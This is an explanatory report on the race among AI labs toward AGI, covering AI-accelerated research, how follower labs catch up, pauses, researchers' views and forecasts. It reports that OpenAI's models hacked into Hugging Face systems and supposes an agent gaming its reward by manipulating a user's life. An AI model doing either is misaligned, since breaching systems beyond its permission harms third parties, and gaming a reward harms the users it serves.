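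To estimate p, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, each point would lead to only about 0.6 of another, so the extra gains would shrink with each round.

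Even 9% is probably too high. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI testing group METR, raised this problem with an earlier Anthropic staff survey. If Anthropic's research sped up less than twofold over those 16 points, as its August risk report suggests, p would be below 4.5%.

But p has probably been rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the value for the latest models could be much higher than an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for p. They also warn that a lab with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could eventually slow down, because many better algorithms help only with more compute.

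A lab's progress might also accelerate only in areas where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. It could then have a huge lead in writing efficient code without being much closer to a system that can do the full range of human mental work.

The feedback could widen a lead even if it is too weak to sustain itself. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a lab whose model is 5 points better would be about 50% more productive than a competitor with the same staff and chips. But this assumes that the competitor can't use the better model. Labs usually sell their models, so the competitor's programmers can often use the leader's best public model.

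### How followers catch up

Publishing is the simplest way for ideas to spread. After Google described AlphaEvolve, other researchers built open-source versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. Meta has built a similar system to speed up the code that runs on its AI chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made some of the company's programs 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

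Staff who change jobs also spread ideas, including ones their old employer kept secret. They can't lawfully take code or documents, but they remember what worked and what failed, which can save a competitor many expensive experiments. California law makes it hard for employers to stop staff from joining competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using contracts in Britain that barred some researchers from joining competitors for up to a year. This suggests the company thinks a year's delay is worth paying for.

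Followers can also train on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, discards those that are clearly wrong and trains a weaker model to reproduce the rest. The weaker model learns from worked examples of good reasoning without repeating the trial and error that produced them.

DeepSeek showed how well a smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on answers from its own, much larger model R1, and another copy directly by reinforcement learning. The first copy scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and the second scored 47%.

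OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation, but the rule is hard to enforce. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are accusations from competitors. Distillation mostly teaches a model to do what the stronger model can already do, so a follower that relies on it will tend to stay behind.

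Open-weight models help even more, because anyone with the hardware can study and adapt them. Epoch AI's lag of about four months is the average time an open-weight model takes to match the best model of any kind. The lag grows until the next strong open-weight model comes out. In early August 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 roughly matched a score that OpenAI had passed in December, so the lag was then about eight months. It is too early to say whether this wider gap will last.

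### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower catching up cheaply. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it didn't fully explain how it trained the model. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's full o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and published its method. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day as investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought.

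DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, or less than 1% of Grok 4's total. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to the widely quoted $5.6 million. It later said that the reinforcement learning for R1 had cost another $294,000.

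But the $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had around $1.6 billion worth of servers, though that is an outside guess.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China was his problem, and that money never had been. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a lead in ideas may last only a few months, but much weaker evidence that a lab with few chips could take the lead, because DeepSeek was copying something OpenAI had already shown to be possible.

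### How a four-month lag could grow

Suppose the leading lab gains 15 ECI points a year, roughly the rate at which the best models have improved since mid-2024, and a follower improves at the same rate but trails by 5 points. The follower will reach the leader's present score in 5/15 of a year, or four months, and the lag will stay the same as long as both keep improving at that rate.

If AI research help doubles the leader's rate to 30 points a year while the follower's stays at 15, the gap grows from 5 points to 20 after a year. The follower would need 16 months to cover that at its current rate. But if the follower's rate also doubles after six months, it gains 22.5 points over the year. The gap is then 12.5 points, which the follower could cover in five months at its new rate.

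| What happens during the year | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab speeds up | 5 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader's rate doubles | 20 points | 16 months |
| The follower's rate doubles too, six months later | 12.5 points | 5 months |

The outcome therefore depends mostly on how soon the follower gets the same help. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported benefiting from AI help with research within three months of each other in 2026, so none of them seems to have gained a lead of the second kind over the others. A smaller lab that can't afford thousands of agents could fall behind all three.

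Measuring such a lead from past scores would understate it. In the second case, the leader would have passed the follower's final score eight months earlier, but the follower would still need 16 months to catch up.

### Pauses and withheld models

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in July 2026 OpenAI found its own models had hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At 15 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about 0.6 points, much less than the index's margin of error. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

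Pausing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a lab down much. On 7 August OpenAI further restricted GPT-6 Astra because it might be dangerously good at hacking. The number of GPUs running reinforcement learning on Astra and similar models fell by 59% the following week, but OpenAI reports that work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September.

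Labs have also held back finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra but had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. A ranking of public models may therefore omit the best model and put the wrong lab first.

Withholding a model could increase a lab's real lead. The lab can still use the model for its own research, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while competitors can't buy it or train on its answers. But the lab loses customers and revenue, and if it also restricts the model internally, it loses much of the research help.

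A long pause would matter more, because a lab with a 5-point lead would lose it by stopping for four months while its competitor kept gaining 15 points a year. Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and it has called for a system that could slow several labs in several countries and check that they comply. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Both companies may be sincere, but a pause that applied equally to every lab would tend to keep the current leaders in front.

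Google was close behind Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. If a serious accident made both stop for several months and Google kept going, it could take the lead without any unusual discovery.

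## What leading researchers say about the path to general intelligence

Researchers who have worked at the biggest AI labs disagree about how much more is needed to build AGI. Demis Hassabis thinks today's methods need at most one or two more big ideas. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expect AI systems to do much of the remaining research themselves. David Silver, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun think AI has to learn in a different way, and each has left a large lab and started a company to try it. If Hassabis is right, a big lab with good researchers, such as Google's, is probably in the best position. If AI systems do much of the research, the lab with the best programming agents and enough chips to run them would have the advantage. A new way of learning could come from almost anywhere, though its inventor might not be the one to build AGI with it.

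### One or two more ideas

In April 2026, Hassabis told Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, that he was fairly sure pretraining, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning would all be part of the final system (Y Combinator, *Demis Hassabis*). He thought current systems still lacked continual learning, long-term reasoning, some kinds of memory, and consistency. He saw about a 50% chance that filling these gaps would take one or two big new ideas rather than just smaller improvements. Three months earlier, he had leaned towards thinking big ideas were needed, according to Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026).

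Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience after training ends. Most models can't do this because their parameters stop changing at that point, as NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* explains. If a user corrects a model on Monday, it may well repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless the software around it supplies the correction again. That software saves notes from earlier sessions and puts them in the context window, the text a model can use at one time.

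Hassabis agreed with Tan that this is "duct tape". A context window can hold a million tokens or more, but a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of live video. The window also fills up with unimportant or wrong information, and the model has to find the fact it needs in all of it.

The obvious alternative, continuing to train the model on each day's experience, tends to damage what it learned before, because a network stores everything in the same parameters and fitting new examples changes them. Researchers described this problem in the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program reduced the damage with experience replay, storing past moves and their results and training on a random sample of them. Hassabis, whose doctorate was on memory, compares this to the way a sleeping brain replays important events. A frontier model has learned from trillions of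 tokens, so replaying enough of them to protect all its skills would be expensive.

Networks can also get worse at learning. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a standard network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the last, about as well as a much simpler model. Repeatedly resetting a few of the network's least useful units worked as a remedy in their experiments, but nobody has publicly shown that it is enough for a frontier model.

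Hassabis has called inconsistency the biggest obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* quoted him in February 2026 describing current models as "jagged intelligences", which can win a gold medal in a mathematics olympiad but get elementary mathematics wrong when someone words the question differently. He hopes to improve their planning by adding the kind of search AlphaGo used. Search was easy to add in Go because the rules determine exactly what each move does. A model planning a business project has to predict the results of its actions, and errors in those predictions build up.

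Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google has the resources to work on larger versions of existing models and on completely new designs at the same time. This is a reasonable argument for Google if AGI needs only a few more ideas, because Google could quickly try out a new method, whoever thought of it.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's definition of AGI is unusually demanding. He told Kantrowitz that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of Einstein or Mozart, and he would add physical skill. AlphaGo found a move that surprised experts, but he wants a system that could invent a game as good as Go from a short description.

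Hassabis's Einstein test is whether a system that knows only the science of an earlier time could make one of Einstein's discoveries. Press accounts give different cut-off years because he has used two versions. Speaking in India in February 2026, he chose 1911 and asked for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In the Y Combinator interview, he chose 1901 and asked for Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity. In coverage of his *Wall Street Journal* profile in October 2026, Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives the 1901 version, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives the 1911 one.

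The 1911 version is probably harder. By 1901 physicists already had puzzling measurements of the speed of light and early forms of some of the equations that special relativity needed. General relativity had much less evidence to start from, mainly a tiny unexplained drift in the orbit of Mercury.

In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack something basic, a mechanism for inventing new explanations. He says they find patterns in data well and are quickly learning to prove what follows from given assumptions, but that inventing an explanation is a different ability. His example is general relativity, which he argues Einstein could not have found if creativity were only a matter of summarising data compactly, because there was so little data to summarise.

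Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing AI in general by whether it can rediscover known breakthroughs. This would be hard to do well because developers would have to exclude every later text from the training data, including modern notes in old books. A single textbook summary could give away the answer. There is also far less text from before 1901 than a frontier model is normally trained on, so a failure might result from too little training data.

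Nearly every human would fail the test, which makes it a strange measure of human-level AI. Hassabis answers that a few people have made such discoveries with ordinary human brains, so a system with all human abilities should be able to make them too. A lab could therefore build a system that does most people's jobs years before it built one that met his definition.

### How Hassabis's estimate has moved

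Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, and in October 2026 he expected it in two to three. The change looks smaller next to his January 2025 estimate of three to five years, which Kantrowitz (2025) quotes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, cites another estimate from a talk at Stanford in about late May 2026.

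| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 |
| About late May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

His latest dates are almost the same as those he gave in January 2025, though he was more cautious in between. He wasn't always consistent within a single trip, either. In India in February 2026, Hindustan Times reported five to ten years, while The Indian Express's *Artificial General Intelligence on the horizon within 5 years* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years".

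Some of the recent change probably reflects better AI agents, which Hassabis regards as practice for AGI. But according to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. Marcus thinks the January 2026 estimate was more sensible and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

### Legg, Kavukcuoglu and Dean

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has predicted roughly the same date for human-level AI since 1999. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Al Fin (2009) reported Legg's prediction that it would arrive between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a long tail of later dates. That puts his median at about the end of 2026. Fortune (2025) gives his median as 2028.

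Legg's predicted date has hardly moved, but the capabilities he expects by then may have changed. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks most people can do, by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that, in about 2031 to 2034. Full AGI is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, which Hassabis now expects several years sooner than Legg does.

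Legg's early forecasts were a little optimistic where they can be checked. He thought computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would be common by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed in the standard ranking did so in 2022. In 2011 he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, which came out in 2022, could play Atari games, chat, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, but couldn't process sound. An error of about three years is still very good for predictions made when hardly anyone took AGI seriously.

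Legg proposes that, to count as minimal AGI, a system should first pass tests of everything people can typically do. Teams of people with full access to its workings should then study it for months without finding a weakness. No system had met that standard by September 2026, when Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. That month he, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's head of research, launched the DeepMind Institute. In their opening essay, they said they expected the remaining gaps "to be closed soon", as quoted in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

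Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, also seems to expect a lot of progress from present methods. In about September 2026 he said Google's basic tools, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, had changed much less than what it does with them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*. Google was now training Gemini to use software and carry out tasks, and it learned much of what it needed from programming. He wouldn't discuss changes to the model's design, so Google may be trying something newer than he described. In November he said AGI was still DeepMind's guiding ambition, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

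Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, avoids arguing about AGI because people mean such different things by it. In an August 2025 podcast, he said the best models were already better than an average person at most non-physical tasks, since most people are bad at things they have never tried. But he said the models still failed at many things and fell short of human experts in some. The models Dean describes already meet the least demanding definitions of human-level AI, so he and Hassabis may disagree more about what the term means than about what the models can do.

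### AI that does the research

Amodei expects AI to help find whatever is missing by taking over more and more of the research, starting with programming. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own.

Dario Amodei isn't convinced that continual learning is a separate obstacle. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that broad training and a very long context window might be enough for most jobs. A million tokens is more than many people read in several days, so a model could in effect study a company's records each time it started work. Amodei was about 90% confident that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch was that it would take one to three years.

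Pachocki has a similar plan with a timetable. In October 2025 he and Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said models could already handle tasks that take people about five hours. He expected them to handle longer tasks as methods improved and as each model was allowed much more computing per problem, perhaps a whole data centre for an important one. OpenAI says it has since met the intern goal.

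Hassabis raised the main objection when he appeared with Amodei at Davos in January 2026. Programming and mathematics suit this approach because a computer can check the results, but a new idea in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He thought it was still unclear whether AI could improve itself this way without people involved. He has also said finding the right question is much harder than answering it.

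AI research falls somewhere between programming and physics. A computer can measure whether a change makes a small model learn faster, usually within hours. Finding out whether a whole line of research was worth starting may take years, and there are too few examples for a model to learn to judge this by trial and error. Pachocki's plan keeps people in charge of the goals, which avoids some of the difficulty, but people may remain a bottleneck.

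If Amodei and Pachocki are right, Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage because they focused on programming agents earlier than Google did. But a lab with equally good agents and twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments. Google would benefit from this if it were willing to take chips away from its customers.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They argue that copying people can make an AI competent at many things but can't take it far beyond what people already know. They also say developers have used up most of the best human writing. They therefore expect further progress to come mainly from data that an AI creates by acting and seeing what happens.

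Silver and Sutton want an agent that learns from a single stream of experience lasting for years, whereas most chatbots deal with one short conversation at a time. The agent would act directly on the world through software, sensors or robots, and many of its rewards would come from measurable results. For example, feedback on a cake recipe would come from someone who had eaten the cake rather than someone guessing from the recipe on a screen. A health agent could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate over many months.

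Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, shows how an agent can learn from such a stream without waiting for the end:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will get from situation s onwards. The agent takes an action, receives the reward r and reaches a new situation, s′. The number γ makes later rewards count for a little less, and α sets how far each experience changes the estimate. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its current situation, receives 1 and then expects 12, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. This suggests the first estimate should have been 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the agent raises the 10 by a tenth of the difference, to 10.18. Over many steps, the effect of a success or failure spreads back to the much earlier decisions that led to it.

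DeepMind has good evidence that this kind of learning can go beyond human examples. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a human game won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by reinforcement learning. With a companion program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

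But a year later, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard while reasoning in ordinary language. It too had used reinforcement learning, which supports Silver and Sutton's view that trial and error is valuable. The result also suggests that a language model is a good place to start, although Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that he considered such models a dead end.

The harder problem is speed, because a health agent has to wait a month to see the effect of a month's exercise, whereas AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself. The agent may also find bad ways to earn its reward, such as improving a user's sleep figures by persuading them to give up an enjoyable job. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback change which measurements count toward the reward, which could help if users notice the problem in time.

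Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system that learns this way instead of from human data. It had no product when it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Google and Nvidia reportedly invested in it.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that today's models are dramatically worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. A model may do very well on programming tests, yet introduce a second bug when fixing the first, then bring back the first when fixing the second. He compared a student who practises programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them with one who practises for 100 hours and does quite well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but labs train their models like the first.

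People also need much less practice. Sutskever noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone designing a score for every manoeuvre. This may be partly because people can tell early when something is going badly. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of steps before it finds out whether its answer is right, and it then has to work out which steps caused any error. An estimate of its chances of success along the way, like V in Sutton's formula, would let it learn sooner. Sutskever said he had further ideas about how to make machines generalise but wouldn't describe them.

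He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when labs could improve their models by using more data and bigger computers. He believed another age of research had begun, because making everything 100 times larger would help but would not transform what AI can do. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person in five to 20 years. It might start out like a bright 15-year-old who knows little but learns any job quickly.

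Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time he spoke to Patel, and investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product or published results. Alphabet and Nvidia were reportedly among those investors, and Google agreed to supply SSI with TPUs. Daniel Gross, another founder, left for Meta within about a year.

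### LeCun's world models

LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and touching things. He wants AI to learn a world model instead.

Google's Genie is a world model too, but it generates a picture of what comes next. LeCun considers this wasteful because much of a scene is impossible to predict and doesn't matter, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed predicting a summary of the scene instead. He called the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A simplified version of what training minimises is:

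loss = |P(E(x), a) − E′(y)|

Here x is what the system sees now, a is an action and y is what it sees afterwards. The encoder E turns x into a list of numbers, and the predictor P uses that list and a to predict the list for y. E′, a slightly older version of the encoder, turns the real y into numbers for comparison. Since the system only has to predict these numbers, the encoder can ignore the leaves and keep the position of a cup.

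The encoder might produce the same numbers for every scene, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. One way to prevent this is to update E′ slowly to match the encoder and never adjust it directly to reduce the loss. Researchers have also tried adding a penalty when the numbers vary too little from one scene to the next.

To plan, the system runs a picture of the goal through the encoder. It then predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

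Meta tested LeCun's approach in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Robots using the model in laboratories that were not in its training data picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from the mental work of an accountant or a lawyer, which LeCun has not yet shown his approach can do.

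LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is in Paris and raised just over $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that commercial uses of the research would take years to develop. LeCun's method can work at least on a small scale. In March 2026, he and colleagues at several universities described a world model with 15 million parameters that learned simple control tasks in a few hours on a single GPU.

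Hassabis agrees that world models matter but told Kantrowitz that language models are not a dead end. He thinks it is still unclear whether they are the only important component of AGI or one of several. Google is therefore working on a version of LeCun's idea, as well as on continual learning. In November 2025 its researchers described Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, so that the network loses less of its old knowledge when it learns new facts.

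### Money and past forecasts

All of these people have something to gain from being believed. Amodei and Pachocki work for companies that need enormous investments, which are easier to justify if AGI is only a few years away. Hassabis is Alphabet's chief scientist. Silver, Sutskever and LeCun each raised more than a billion dollars by telling investors that the large labs were missing something.

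These researchers may still be sincere. LeCun published his plan in 2022, more than three years before he left Meta, and criticised language models while Meta was spending heavily on them. Legg made his first forecast over a decade before DeepMind existed. Sutton has argued for learning from experience throughout his career, most of it at universities.

Their earlier predictions are a better reason for caution. In 2022 LeCun said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer a question about this a year later. He also argued that mistakes would make long answers unreliable. If a model has a 1% chance of error with each token, and one error ruins the answer, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tokens and almost none of getting through 1,000. But reasoning models often correct their mistakes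 partway through, and they now solve difficult problems by writing many thousands of tokens.

LeCun was less extreme about timing. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes him as saying, while he was at Meta, that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer.

Amodei has forecast some advances too early, but at least one of his forecasts was about right. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and that roughly happened. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that some teams at Anthropic had reached 90%, but in mid-2026 the company put its overall figure at just over 80%, and most companies use AI much less. In January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he predicted that AI would be better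 than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, which means by January 2028.

By 2017 Sutskever had decided that big computers mattered more than ideas, but he now stresses ideas again. In December 2024 he said that pretraining "as we know it will end" because the internet was running out of new text. A year later Oriol Vinyals, then one of Gemini's leaders, credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to better pretraining and saw no limit yet.

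Since 2022, researchers who expected language models to keep improving have made more accurate predictions than those who doubted them. This is some evidence for the views of Hassabis, Amodei and Pachocki, but it isn't conclusive, because the methods could keep improving for years and still fail to produce something like continual learning.

### Would a missing idea favour a small company?

Sutskever gave Patel the best case for a small company. He argued that testing a new idea doesn't usually take the largest computer, pointing out that AlexNet used only two GPUs and that none of the original transformer experiments used more than 64. The big labs also use much of their computing to serve customers, so the gap in computing for research is smaller than it appears. He thought the field now had more companies than ideas, since nearly everybody was trying to scale up the same methods.

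These researchers' companies still have far less to spend on computing than OpenAI. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year, enough to repeat one training run like Grok 4's and do some smaller experiments. Spending $1 billion would use up nearly everything Silver's or LeCun's company has raised, while SSI could spend that much each year for three years. OpenAI's research computing alone cost more than $8 billion in 2025.

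A small company would also have to stay ahead after its idea worked. According to a commenter's summary of an argument on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, the big labs are mostly happy to scale up what they have, but they could all start looking for a new approach at once if that stopped working. If they knew a new approach existed, they would probably catch up quickly, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's reasoning models.

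Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), gives another reason to expect the large labs to benefit. He argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing eventually beat cleverer methods that relied on human knowledge. If learning from experience is one of these general methods, a company with a million chips will get more out of it than one with 50,000.

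A small company would have the best chance with a method that needs very little data and computing. Sutskever hopes to find such a method, and a machine that learned as efficiently as a teenager might not need a huge training run. A small company could also get ahead if a large lab understood a new idea but neglected it, as Google did with the transformer. OpenAI built on the transformer, but by the time it was competing seriously to build AGI, it had become a large lab itself.

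Small companies can also be bought or lose their staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and hired Gross after Sutskever refused. Google has reportedly invested in SSI and Ineffable Intelligence, so it would share in the profits if either succeeded. But to use that company's method, it would still have to buy the company, license the work or find the idea itself.

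## What forecasters say about who will be first

Forecasters expect a company to build AGI first, and they give Google a better chance than any other single company. In October 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a for-profit company would be first at 87%. Google's parent, Alphabet, had about a one-in-three chance in June, ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet's estimated chance has hardly changed since 2025, while betting odds on who will have the best model at the end of a month have swung widely. However, few people have made the long-term forecasts, and nobody can check them yet.

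### Companies, governments, nonprofits and universities

Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) has several versions, one for each type of builder, which people answer separately. In late October 2026, 129 forecasters gave a for-profit corporation an 87% chance of developing the first AGI, and 97 gave a government project 11%. The figures for the other types, from November 2025 or earlier, were 10% for a nonprofit and 4% for a university, the subject of MaxR's version.

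These four numbers add up to 112%. Dividing each by 1.12 brings the total to 100%, apart from rounding. The last column of the table shows the July 2025 answers to a related Metaculus question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Type of builder | First AGI | First AGI, rescaled | First transformative AI |
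|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 87% | 78% | 76% |
| Government | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Nonprofit | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| University | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Open-source community | – | – | 5% |
| Other | – | – | 1% |

A total above 100% can be correct, because one builder can belong to two categories. OpenAI is a for-profit company, but a nonprofit appoints its directors, so a forecaster could reasonably count it as both. If every possible builder fits at least one category and none fits more than two, a total of 112% means a 12% chance that the winner fits two.

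Companies and governments can overlap too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew one of them, Claude Fable 5, until 1 July, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). One such order doesn't turn a company into a government project, but if officials were giving Anthropic weekly orders when it built AGI, people would argue about how to settle both questions.

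Rescaling treats the whole excess as error, so 78% is probably too low for companies. The market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, avoids this problem because raising one option's probability lowers the others. In November 2025, its company options added up to about 91%. A government or group of governments had 9%, and universities, nonprofits and independent researchers had 0.7% combined. OpenAI has its own option, which may be why the nonprofits' share is so much smaller than on Metaculus.

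The probabilities for the question about transformative AI add up to 106%, so they aren't fully consistent either. Forecasters gave governments a somewhat better chance on this question, 15%, perhaps because officials would have a stronger reason to step in if a system could transform the economy. That is still well below the 28% base rate from past inventions.

These numbers have barely changed in the past two years. Forecasters put the chance that a for-profit organization will be first at 90% in July 2025 and 89% that October. They gave a government project a 10% chance in February 2025, when the middle half of the answers on Metaculus ranged from 6% to 15%.

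### Which company

In August 2025, Metaculus added a question about individual companies, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). At some point in the next three months, the question had 61 forecasters, who put Alphabet well ahead. The table compares their odds with later ones and with those from the Manifold market.

| Forecast | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
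| Metaculus, August to November 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Metaculus, 21 November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 20% | 31% (with Microsoft) | 16% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 24% | 29% (with Microsoft) | 12% |

On 21 November, three days after Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, Alphabet's chance was less than a percentage point higher than in the earlier figures. Metaculus listed the 21 November odds beside RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024).

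By June 2026, 78 people had made forecasts. Anthropic had gained almost nine points since November and passed OpenAI, according to Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* Most of its gain came from companies outside the top three. Alphabet lost only two points, although its models were falling behind at the time.

Forecasters seem to have rated Alphabet generously, given that its models had led Epoch AI's index for only about 45 days. They may have expected a long race, in which its chips and profits would count for more. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, but by late October it had moved up to November 2030. A shorter race should favour the companies already ahead, which in June were Anthropic and OpenAI.

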